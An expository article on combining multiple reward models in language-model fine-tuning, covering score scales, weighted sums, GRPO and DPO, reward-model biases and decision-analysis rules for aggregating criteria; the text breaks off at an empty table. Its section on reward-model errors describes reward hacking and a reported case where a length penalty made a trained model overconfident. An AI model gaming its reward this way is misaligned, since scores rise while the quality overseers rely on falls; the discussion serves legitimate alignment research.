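# Combining several imperfect reward models in fine-tuning so that no criterion dominates unnoticed

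## Why several reward models are combined, and how one can dominate

In fine-tuning, developers change the behavior of a language model that already writes fluent text. Much of fine-tuning uses rewards. The model writes several answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores come from plain rules, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Others come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to score responses on some quality, usually from comparisons made by people or other AI systems. A reward's criterion is the quality it is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

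One score is rarely enough, because criteria conflict. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, give the example of the prompt "Help me to lower my taxes". Suggesting tax evasion is helpful in a narrow sense but harmful, while suggesting a move to a low-tax country is harmless but useless to most people. A single reward for "good answers" would fix the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness inside the reward model, where nobody can inspect or adjust it. Separate rewards at least keep the criteria distinct until someone combines them.

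Rewards are also combined because many criteria can be checked with a simple rule instead of a reward model, and such rules are easy to add. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) train code-writing models on seven rewards at once: small ones for format, valid syntax and compilation, and larger ones for running without errors, passing every test, resembling a reference solution and running fast. Some rewards are added only to offset a fault in another, such as a length penalty used with a reward model that overrates long answers.

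The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a number, called its stated weight, and adds the results. According to *SAW* (2026), standard practice keeps these weights constant throughout training. How accurately the stated weights express priorities depends on where the scores come from.

### How comparisons become scores

The training data for a typical reward model consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label saying which response the judge preferred. To turn these labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

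P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) as small as possible on average, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

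Only the differences between scores matter, as Lambert (2025) shows from the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability. The added amount can even vary by prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that r(x, y) + C(x) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y) for any function C of the prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a harmlessness score of 0 does not mean "neutral", and a score of 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a score of 1 on another.

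The spread of the scores is harder to interpret. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model, where the noise in the judgements has a scale of exactly 1. A reward gap is therefore measured in units of that noise. If labellers split 60–40 over which of two answers is more helpful, a gap of 0.4 fits their labels. If they agree 99 times in 100 over which is safer, the gap has to be about 4.6. Where they agree every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the spread also depends on how long the developers trained the reward model. A wide spread on harmlessness thus mostly reflects how consistent the labels were, not how much harmlessness matters.

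The labels also don't show how to weigh one criterion against another. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, it provides no basis for comparing scores across the two. The same reasoning applies to criteria. If separate sets of labels rank answers by helpfulness and by harmlessness, they don't determine how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

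### The weighted sum and its exact optimum

The language model being trained is called the policy, and for each prompt it assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the same model before this stage. Developers maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

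With rewards r₁, …, r_K and weights w₁, …, w_K, the objective for one prompt is to maximise

(average over y drawn from π of Σ w_k r_k(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Write R(y) for the weighted sum. Add a term λ that forces the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

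R(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives R(y)/β in the exponent, plus a constant that is the same for every response. The constant only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, which leaves

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Σ w_k r_k(x, y) / β).

The solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave. For two responses a and b it reads

π(a) / π(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp(Σ w_k [r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)] / β),

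and most of what matters about weights is visible in that line. Prompt-only shifts cancel, so the arbitrary zero point does no damage here. Scale does not cancel. Multiplying one reward by ten has exactly the effect of multiplying its weight by ten, so a stated weight means little until one knows the spread of the reward it multiplies.

Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β, because exp(2R/β) = exp(R/(β/2)). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that scaling the reward by c at fixed β is the same as dividing β by c. The ratios between the weights set the trade-off between rewards, and their overall size sets how far the policy may drift from the reference. Two runs with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) and the same β both weight the rewards equally, but the second may drift further from the reference.

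### How training uses the scores

Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a language model, because normalising the probabilities requires summing over every possible response. Training instead moves toward it in steps, and two methods for this appear repeatedly in the literature on combined rewards.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. Each response gets an advantage, a number for how much better it scored than the others:

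advantage = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of adding several rewards and then computing the advantage from the total. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, doubling every weight leaves the advantages unchanged, though the ratios between the weights still matter. In the objective above, doubling the weights is equivalent to halving β, but this equivalence does not hold for GRPO's update.

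Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. This works because the formula for the exact optimum can be rearranged to give the reward as β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the policy itself defines an implicit reward.

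Implicit rewards can differ widely in spread even when the criterion has the same name. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for harmlessness with DPO on two public datasets. The average implicit-reward gap between preferred and rejected responses was 0.925 on HH-RLHF and about fifteen times as large, 14.07, on PKU-SafeRLHF.

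### How reward models go wrong

So far the scores have been awkward to compare but otherwise sound. In practice they also contain errors.

Some of a reward model's error is noise. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smaller ones gave noisier signals, and developers needed extra measures, including a KL penalty, to keep training stable. Policies trained on the smaller models also got worse at mathematics and code.

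Bias is more worrying than noise because it does not average out. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, and found that scores were affected by an answer's length, agreement with the user, expressed confidence, position and resemblance to a particular model's style. To test the effect of length, they gave each reward model a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Hedging had an even larger effect. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

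Some reward model errors hardly show up in tests but matter a great deal in training. A response that scores far too high may be so rare that no benchmark includes it. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, so a rare one can become common over thousands of updates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up while the quality it is meant to measure goes down.

Adding a second reward to correct the first does not reliably help. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a strong reward model minus a length penalty, which is a weighted sum of two rewards. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and held steady on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was the cause. The experiment used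 only one small model and one reward model, though it ran four random seeds for each penalty strength. The proposed mechanism, which is quite general, is that length and confidence both correlate with a high score, so when training can no longer raise the score through one, it does so through the other.

### What dominance means

Dominance means that, contrary to the stated priorities, one reward determines most of the training signal or improving one criterion makes the others worse. If a team gives correctness nine times the weight of brevity and correctness then determines most of the signal, nothing has gone wrong. The problem is a gap between a reward's stated weight and its effective weight, which is its actual influence on the combined signal.

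Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. When raw scores are summed, the relative influence of the two criteria also depends on how widely each one's scores vary. The same weights can therefore produce almost any effective ratio. Even a large weight may not improve the criterion it is assigned to. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weighting three quality dimensions 3:1:1 did not improve the one weighted most heavily. The paper's tentative explanation is that the starting model's outputs were already similar on that dimension, so there was little to learn from in training.

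A reward can come to dominate by four routes:

- Larger spread: a reward whose scores vary more between answers moves the total more, as with a model that Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained to translate into readable Japanese and that stopped writing Japanese.
- Correlation: rewards that rise and fall together reinforce each other in the sum and act like one reward with a larger weight.
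- Easier optimisation: when one reward is much easier to raise than the others, Liu and colleagues found, training often maximises it whatever the weights.
- Later position in a sequence: when developers train on one criterion after another, the later stage can erode the earlier one, and in one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228.

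All four are easy to overlook because the combined reward, which developers watch most closely, can rise steadily while one of its parts falls.

In an invented example of the first route, a policy produces four answers to one prompt. One reward model scores them for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The developers care equally about both criteria, so they give each score a weight of 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum |
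|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| D | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A has the highest sum, though it is the least harmless of the four answers. Ranking by the sum puts all four in order of helpfulness, because the harmlessness scores span only 0.8 points, while the smallest gap in helpfulness, between C and B, is a full point. Shuffling the harmlessness scores among the answers would not change the ranking. Under other rules for combining the same scores, other answers come first. Whether A is a mistake depends on how much harm the developers would accept for how much help.

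## Deciding which trade-offs are acceptable before choosing a formula

How much harm to accept for a given amount of help depends on a team's priorities and can't be derived from a formula. But every formula for combining scores implies some trade-off between the two, so a team that picks the formula first accepts a trade-off it hasn't examined.

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the study of how to choose when several criteria conflict. Its methods come largely from planning and public spending. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual, credits a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with the first complete account. Combining rewards has the same structure, with answers as the options and rewards as their scores. The main difference is that planners compare a few options once and can look at the result, while training applies the combining rule to many new answers,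 most of which nobody reads.

The four answers in the invented example are enough to compare the rules. Their (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores are A (6, 0.2), B (4, 0.7), C (3, 0.9) and D (1, 1.0).

### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted sum w₁x + w₂y, gaining w₂/w₁ units of x makes up for losing one unit of y, so the ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between x and y. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive this for any number of criteria. They conclude that weights in a sum can only be trade-off ratios, and that the compilers of country rankings are wrong to treat them as degrees of importance. In their example, a sustainability index treats one percentage point of protected species as worth €100 million of GDP. If the index switches to GDP per head, the same trade-off might come to €100 per head, and the ratio of the weights drops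 from 100,000,000 to 100 even though nobody's view of the species' importance has changed.

The developers in the invented example gave both rewards a weight of 1, which made a full point of harmlessness worth one point of helpfulness, so A won. Other weights can change the winner. If the weight on helpfulness stays at 1 and the weight on harmlessness is w, B beats A when 4 + 0.7w > 6 + 0.2w, which means w is above 4. B beats C when 4 + 0.7w > 3 + 0.9w, which means w is below 5. Comparing the remaining pairs in the same way shows which option wins at each value of w.

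| Weight on harmlessness (helpfulness = 1) | Highest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| below 4 | A |
| 4 to 5 | B |
| 5 to 20 | C |
| above 20 | D |

Only a very narrow range of weights puts B first, although many people would probably call it the most balanced answer. On a graph of the two scores, B lies just outside the straight line from A to C. If its helpfulness were 3.8 instead of 4, it would fall inside the line and no weights would put it first. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, describes the same effect with two job candidates who each score 9 on one criterion and 1 on the other, and a reasonable all-rounder whom no weighted sum selects. He also reports a case from Poland, where a law required the organisers of public tenders to state their weights. They soon found that they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. A team that wants balanced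 answers may not be able to get them by adjusting weights.

The issue is compensation, which means allowing a high score on one criterion to make up for a low score on another. A weighted sum puts no limit on compensation, so enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm. Similarly, in Munda and Nardo's example of an environmental index, clean air can offset the loss of drinking water.

### When adding makes sense

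Scores can be added only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that how good a score is on one criterion does not depend on the scores on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a restaurant, where most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine depends on the dish. With three or more criteria, the acceptable trade-off between any two must stay the same whatever the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the UK civil service, says it is a warning sign when people asked for a judgement reply "it depends" and name another criterion.

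Language model rewards can easily break this condition. A confident tone improves a correct answer and makes a wrong one worse, but a separate reward for confidence adds the same amount to the score in both cases. The simplest fix is often to redefine the criterion, for instance by rewarding confidence that matches correctness. Correlation between two rewards may distort their effective weights, but it doesn't by itself make adding them wrong. Cars with nicer interiors tend to cost more, as the manual points out, yet buyers can judge interior and price separately.

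The scores also need to be on interval scales, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in value to the people deciding. The zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The team can still use a sum when returns diminish like this, by first converting each raw score into value with a curve.

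Reward models only partly meet this requirement, because a gap between Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently judges prefer one answer, not how much better it is. Someone has to check, on actual pairs of answers, whether a gap of 2 is worth about twice a gap of 1.

### Setting weights by comparing swings

Asking people how important harmlessness is produces a number with no unit. In swing weighting, they instead judge how much it matters to move from the worst level to the best on each criterion.

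1. Fix a worst and a best level for each criterion. In the example, helpfulness runs from 1 to 6 and harmlessness from 0.2 to 1.0.
2. Imagine an answer at the worst level on everything. Decide which criterion would be most worth raising to its best level, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Rate every other swing against it, so that a swing worth half as much gets 50.
4. Divide each rating by the length of the swing in raw units. The result is the weight for the raw score.

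The imaginary starting answer here is (1, 0.2), useless and harmful. Raising only its helpfulness gives A, at (6, 0.2), and raising only its harmlessness gives D, at (1, 1.0). The developers have to say how much each improvement is worth relative to the other. Suppose they rate the improvement in helpfulness at 100 and the improvement in harmlessness at 70. The weights are then 100/5 = 20 for helpfulness and 70/0.8 = 87.5 for harmlessness, so harmlessness has about 4.4 times the weight of helpfulness, and B scores highest. If they rate the two improvements equally, the ratio is 6.25 and C scores highest, whereas weights of 1 and 1 selected A.

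A criterion that everyone calls vital can rightly receive a low weight if the options hardly differ on it. In the manual's worked example, a family is choosing a toaster, and the father cares most about even toasting. His daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist toasts evenly enough, so the family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and the £12 price difference 30. Safety can likewise receive a low weight if the options are about equally safe.

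This is riskier in training than in a shop, because training changes the options. A starting model may produce almost no harmful answers, which makes the harmlessness swing look small, but the model may later give answers well outside that range. It seems wiser to set the worst level by what training could plausibly produce. MCDA calls this a global scale, whereas a local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options present. If the range changes, the weight also needs to change, and people tend to adjust it too little.

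*Multi-criteria analysis* recommends that members of a group write down their ratings before any discussion, that those with extreme ratings then explain them, and that a smaller group with a broad view makes the final decision. Participants may not need to agree fully on the ratings. With helpfulness at 100, every harmlessness rating between 80 and 320 leads to C, so people whose ratings differ by a factor of three could still arrive at C.

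The trade-off method is stricter, and Munda and Nardo consider it the only procedure that gives weights an unambiguous meaning. The team takes two options that differ on two criteria and adjusts one score until the options seem equally good. If 0.9 extra points of helpfulness would make up for lowering B's harmlessness from 0.7 to 0.5, harmlessness should get 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times the weight of helpfulness. Munda and Nardo add that the method can't be used when the scores are uncertain, and reward-model scores always are. Repeating the comparison on many pairs would average out noise but not bias. The method still works as a check on swing weights, since a large disagreement between the two suggests that people misunderstood one of the questions.

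### Products, minimums and ordered averages

In the weighted product, x^w₁ · y^w₂, trade-offs depend on percentage changes rather than fixed amounts. Offsetting a 1% loss in y takes roughly a (w₂/w₁)% gain in x, so the lower y gets, the more x is needed to make up for each further unit of y lost. Changing a criterion's units multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A zero on any criterion makes the product zero, which Tofallis compares to a veto.

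All this depends on a ratio scale, one with a true zero, such as the share of tests a program passes. Reward-model scores have no true zero. With equal exponents, the raw products are 1.2 for A, 2.8 for B, 2.7 for C and 1.0 for D, so B wins. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry model, but it makes C win with 3.6 against B's 3.5. Adding 20 instead makes D win. Negative scores are worse, because two bad scores multiply to a positive number.

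Another option is to score each answer by its weakest criterion. That requires comparing a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score, so both need a common scale. Range scaling subtracts the lowest score on a criterion and divides by the distance between lowest and highest:

| Answer | Helpfulness, range-scaled | Harmlessness, range-scaled | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
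| B | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

B has the highest minimum score, and C has the highest mean. With the minimum, a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a low score on another, so making C even more harmless would not raise its combined score.

Between the two lies the ordered weighted average, which Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, traces to a 1988 paper by Ronald Yager. It sorts an answer's scores from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, and attaches the weights to the positions:

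ω₁x₍₁₎ + ω₂x₍₂₎ + … + ωₙx₍ₙ₎, with the weights adding up to 1.

Putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. On the four answers, B wins when the lower score carries more than about 0.56 of the weight, C wins between about 0.24 and 0.56, and A and D tie for first place below that. They tie because the rule treats the criteria as interchangeable, which also means that nobody can use it to express that harmlessness matters more than helpfulness.

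Range scaling is a rather crude way to put criteria on a common scale. A's helpfulness becomes 1 only because A was the most helpful of four answers. Labreuche and Grabisch (2008), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales in multicriteria decision making*, instead fix two reference levels that mean the same thing for every criterion, with 0 as completely unacceptable and 1 as perfectly satisfactory. For rewards, a team could choose example answers at each level, score them, and scale all other scores against them.

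### Criteria that interact

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2019), in *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, use school marks to explain interactions between criteria. Students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics too, so counting both marks in full overrates them. Because of this redundancy, the two subjects together should weigh less than the sum of their separate weights. Students are less often good at both mathematics and literature, and a school may want to give a bonus to those who are, which is called synergy.

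In one example, a school's dean compares three students whose marks in mathematics and physics are (28, 28), (26, 30) and (30, 26), and prefers them in that order. No weighted average of the marks can produce this order, because the first student beats the second only if mathematics has more weight than physics, and the second beats the third only if physics has more weight than mathematics.

The Choquet integral handles such preferences by giving a weight to every subset of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. For two scores x and y on a common scale it reduces to

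a·x + b·y + c·min(x, y), with c = 1 − a − b.

Here a is the value of a perfect score on the first criterion with nothing on the second, and b is the value of the reverse. Both lie between 0 and 1. A positive c is a bonus for doing well on both criteria, and a negative c is a deduction for overlap. With c = 0 the formula is a weighted average, and with a = b = 0 it is the minimum. Setting a = b gives the ordered weighted averages. For the dean, a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4 give 28, 27.6 and 26.8, which is the right order.

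Marichal reports a theorem that every rule for combining two criteria has this form if it meets two conditions. Its output must never fall when a score rises, and when both scores are shifted and stretched by the same amounts, the output must shift and stretch by those amounts too. For two criteria on a common interval scale, choosing a rule therefore means choosing a and b.

The dean's numbers give the four answers scores of 0.20 for A, 0.61 for B, 0.59 for C and 0.40 for D when applied to their range-scaled helpfulness and harmlessness. B wins, even though harmlessness alone counts twice as much as helpfulness alone. A weighted average with the same two-to-one ratio picks C. The Choquet form can favour both balance and harmlessness because its weights depend on which score is lower. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4 when helpfulness is lower, but the weights are 0.2 and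 0.8 when harmlessness is lower.

However, the number of parameters grows quickly. With seven rewards, as many as Hu and colleagues used for code, there are 126 parameters to set, compared with seven for a weighted sum. Even that may not be enough, since the same dean judges weaker students differently and values one relatively good mark above two middling ones. Arcidiacono and colleagues therefore let the weights vary with the level of the marks. Few teams are likely to have clear enough preferences to set so many parameters, so a synergy term for one or two important pairs seems more realistic.

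### Rules that limit or refuse compensation

A lexicographic order ranks by the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. Putting harmlessness first gives the ranking D, C, B, A. The rule needs only the order of the scores within each criterion, so it requires no common scale or exchange rate between criteria.

If helpfulness only breaks ties in harmlessness, it hardly counts, because reward models produce decimals and exact ties almost never happen. D beats C by scoring 0.1 higher on harmlessness, although C is much more helpful. Counting small differences as ties can leave no best answer. If harmlessness scores within 0.25 of each other tie, then B beats C and C beats D on helpfulness, but D beats B on harmlessness. Fixed bands avoid this problem. If every harmlessness score of 0.6 or more counts as "acceptable", then B, C and D tie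 on harmlessness and B wins on helpfulness.

Outranking methods compare options in pairs. Bernard Roy and colleagues introduced the best-known family, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In its simplest version, option x outranks option y if two conditions hold:

- the criteria on which x is at least as good as y together carry at least a weight s, where all the weights add up to 1;
- on no criterion k is x worse than y by more than a veto threshold v_k.

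The weights here work like votes, so they can express importance. Suppose helpfulness has 0.6 of the votes, harmlessness has 0.4, s is 0.6, and the only veto applies to a harmlessness deficit above 0.4. B then outranks C and D, and C outranks D. A has enough votes to outrank all three, but the veto blocks it each time. None of them outranks A either, because harmlessness alone carries only 0.4 of the votes, which is less than s. The method leaves A and B incomparable, so someone has to decide between them.

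*An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* lists two features of these methods: the scales need not be commensurable, and gains do not systematically compensate for losses. A veto threshold still requires differences on its own criterion to be meaningful. A simpler way to limit compensation, which the Government Analysis Function mentions, is to set an absolute minimum on a criterion and discard any option below it before summing the scores. With a harmlessness minimum of 0.5, this rule discards A, and the raw sum then selects B.

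### Cycles and reversals

Ranking the answers on each criterion and taking a majority vote avoids the difficulty of setting exchange rates, but with three criteria the vote can leave no overall winner. Suppose the rankings of three answers are P > Q > R on helpfulness, Q > R > P on harmlessness, and R > P > Q on brevity. Then P beats Q on helpfulness and brevity, Q beats R on helpfulness and harmlessness, and R beats P on harmlessness and brevity, so each answer loses to another by two to one.

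Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. His theorem covers rules that can combine any separate rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking without cycles. If such a rule ranks x above y whenever every criterion does, and its ranking of x and y depends only on how the criteria rank those two, then it must follow one particular criterion whenever that criterion ranks one option above another, as a harmlessness-first rule follows harmlessness.

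The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A weighted sum avoids it by using the size of the differences between scores, but Amartya Sen extended the result to numerical scores whose units can't be compared across criteria. A team that wants neither cycles nor a dictator therefore has to decide how units of one criterion compare with units of another.

Rescaling each criterion automatically, instead of making that judgement, makes the result depend on which options are present. Standardising subtracts a criterion's mean and divides by its standard deviation. On the four answers, the sums of the standardised scores are 0.37 for C, 0.28 for B, −0.24 for A and −0.41 for D. If D, which came last, is removed and the rest are standardised again, B leads with 0.07, A has −0.02, and C falls from first place to last with −0.05, although nothing about A, B or C has changed. With D included,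 standardising made a point of harmlessness worth about 5.8 points of helpfulness, the ratio of the two standard deviations. Removing D lowered that ratio to 4.2.

Tofallis gives a similar case in which five job candidates are scored on four criteria, and each score is divided by the highest score on that criterion. Removing the bottom two candidates reverses the order of the other three. In another of his examples, with six candidates and fixed weights, one candidate ranks anywhere from second to sixth depending on which of four common rescaling methods the analyst uses.

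*Multi-criteria analysis* maintains that local and global scales should lead to the same ranking. That holds if people reset the weights whenever the scale changes, but the ranking can reverse if they keep the weights fixed. In training, each prompt brings a new group of answers, which changes a local scale, and nobody resets the weights. Fixed reference levels are therefore less likely to cause reversals.

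### Which rules can serve as a training reward

Methods such as GRPO need a number for each response. Sums, products, minimums, ordered averages and the Choquet integral all supply one. Outranking doesn't, and a lexicographic order has to be converted into one. If harmlessness is scored in bands and helpfulness has a limited range, adding a fixed bonus for each higher band reproduces the order exactly, as long as the bonus is larger than the whole helpfulness range. With unbanded scores, no fixed weight is large enough, because a harmlessness difference of 0.001 would have to outweigh five points of helpfulness, and the next difference might be smaller still.

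| Rule | First on the four answers | Compensation | What the scores must provide | Number per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum, weights 1 and 1 | A | unlimited | meaningful differences, and an exchange rate | yes |
| Sum of standardised scores | C | unlimited | meaningful differences; the group sets the exchange rate | yes, but it depends on the group |
| Product of raw scores | B | partial, none at zero | a true zero | yes |
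| Minimum of range-scaled scores | B | none | a common scale, order only | yes |
| Ordered weighted average | B or C for most weights | depends on the weights | a common scale with meaningful differences | yes |
| Choquet integral (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | B | partial | a common scale with meaningful differences | yes |
| Harmlessness first | D | none | order within each criterion | only with bands |
| Outranking with a veto | A and B, undecided | limited by the veto | order, plus differences for the veto | no |

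A rule that only compares answers, such as a lexicographic or outranking rule, could still label the pairs for DPO and leave out those it can't decide. The labels should not form cycles, because DPO fits an implicit score to each response and no scores can satisfy P over Q, Q over R and R over P. Such rules also suit choosing among a few finished models, where a ranking is enough.

Supplying a number is not quite enough. Two formulas that always rank the options the same way are equally good in ordinary decision analysis, but they may not be in training, because the size of the differences between scores determines how strongly training changes the policy. For example, a weighted product and its natural logarithm produce the same ranking, but B leads C by 0.1 under the product and by only 0.04 under the logarithm. With the same KL penalty, their exact optimal policies differ.

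### Questions that point to a rule

A team can narrow the choice considerably before training anything by answering three questions, preferably while looking at real pairs of answers.

- Is any loss unacceptable at any price? People often say yes in general and no in particular. A useful test is whether they would accept 0.01 less harmlessness in exchange for turning a useless answer into an excellent one. If they would, harmlessness has a price and a weighted sum with a high weight may do. If they wouldn't below some level, that level calls for a minimum or a veto, with trade-offs allowed only above it. Strict lexicographic order fits only those who refuse at every level.
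- What do the scores mean? If only their order is reliable, the choice is between a lexicographic rule and outranking. Meaningful differences allow a weighted sum with swing weights. A product needs a true zero on every criterion, and minimums, ordered averages and the Choquet integral need reference levels that mean the same on each.
- Does the value of one criterion depend on another? If nobody answers "it depends", adding is fine. Otherwise the team can try redefining the criteria first. If one quality is worthless without another, as a fast program is if it gives wrong results, a conditional reward fits, one paid only when the other reward has reached a threshold. If two qualities are worth more together than apart, the min(x, y) term of the Choquet integral expresses that directly.

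## Measuring how much each reward counts in the training signal

A team can set the stated weights before training, but it has to measure the effective weights because they depend on how the scores vary across the answers the policy produces.

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward's spread affects its weight in the training signal. Each reward is r_k = μ_k + σ_k z_k, where μ_k is its mean, σ_k its standard deviation and z_k its standardised score. GRPO subtracts the group mean from the weighted sum Σ w_k r_k, which removes every μ_k and leaves Σ w_k σ_k z_k. The weight on each standardised score is therefore w_k σ_k. In the running example, where both stated weights are 1, this gives 1.80 for helpfulness and 0.31 for harmlessness. But the calculation ignores correlation, which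 is −0.94 between these two rewards.

### The covariance share

One measure takes in both spread and correlation. If R is the weighted sum, then

covariance share of reward k = w_k Cov(r_k, R) / Var(R).

The shares add up to one, because the terms w_k Cov(r_k, R) add up to Cov(R, R), which is Var(R).

Across the four answers, helpfulness has a variance of 3.25, harmlessness has a variance of 0.095, and their covariance is −0.525. With equal weights, Var(R) is 3.25 + 0.095 − 2 × 0.525 = 2.295. The shares are

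- helpfulness: (3.25 − 0.525) / 2.295 = 1.19
- harmlessness: (0.095 − 0.525) / 2.295 = −0.19.

A negative share means answers with a higher total tend to score lower on that reward. Training on the sum therefore tends to reinforce answers with lower harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness has a positive weight.

The exact optimum from earlier, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), makes this more precise. Let t = 1/β. The policy equals the reference policy at t = 0 and moves away from it as t grows. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to t is R(y) minus the average of R. The average of r_k therefore changes at the rate Cov(r_k, R), and the average of R rises at the rate Var(R). So the covariance share is the fraction of the total's initial rise that comes from reward k. In the example, helpfulness contributes 119% of the rise and harmlessness contributes −19%. This is only an approximation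 for a real network, which can't adjust each answer independently.

The shares are easy to misread for two reasons. First, they depend on the squares of the weights, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the stated weights. Two uncorrelated, standardised rewards with weights 2 and 1 have shares of 80% and 20%, rather than 67% and 33%. Second, the shares can become very large when rewards nearly cancel. The swing weights from the previous section, which give harmlessness about 4.4 times the weight of helpfulness, produce shares of 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness share is more negative than before because the total reward R now varies much less. But Cov(harmlessness, R) has shrunk from −0.43 to −0.11, so harmlessness would fall more slowly. The covariance is therefore worth recording as well as the share.

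No other formula would entirely settle how much each reward counts. Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated.

### Stated and measured influence in published rankings

The covariance share comes from research on test scoring in the late 1960s, where Julian Stanley and Marilyn Wang called it the effective weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that a quantity that can be negative is not a portion of variance. They use Karl Pearson's correlation ratio instead:

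correlation ratio of x = Var(average of y given x) / Var(y).

The first-order sensitivity index of a reward x is the fraction by which the variance of the total reward y would fall, on average, if x were held fixed. It also captures curved relationships between x and y, and it equals their squared correlation when the relationship is a straight line.

Paruolo and colleagues applied it to six published indices, each combining several indicators into one score for a country or university. The results for three of them include some large gaps.

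| Index | Component | Stated weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
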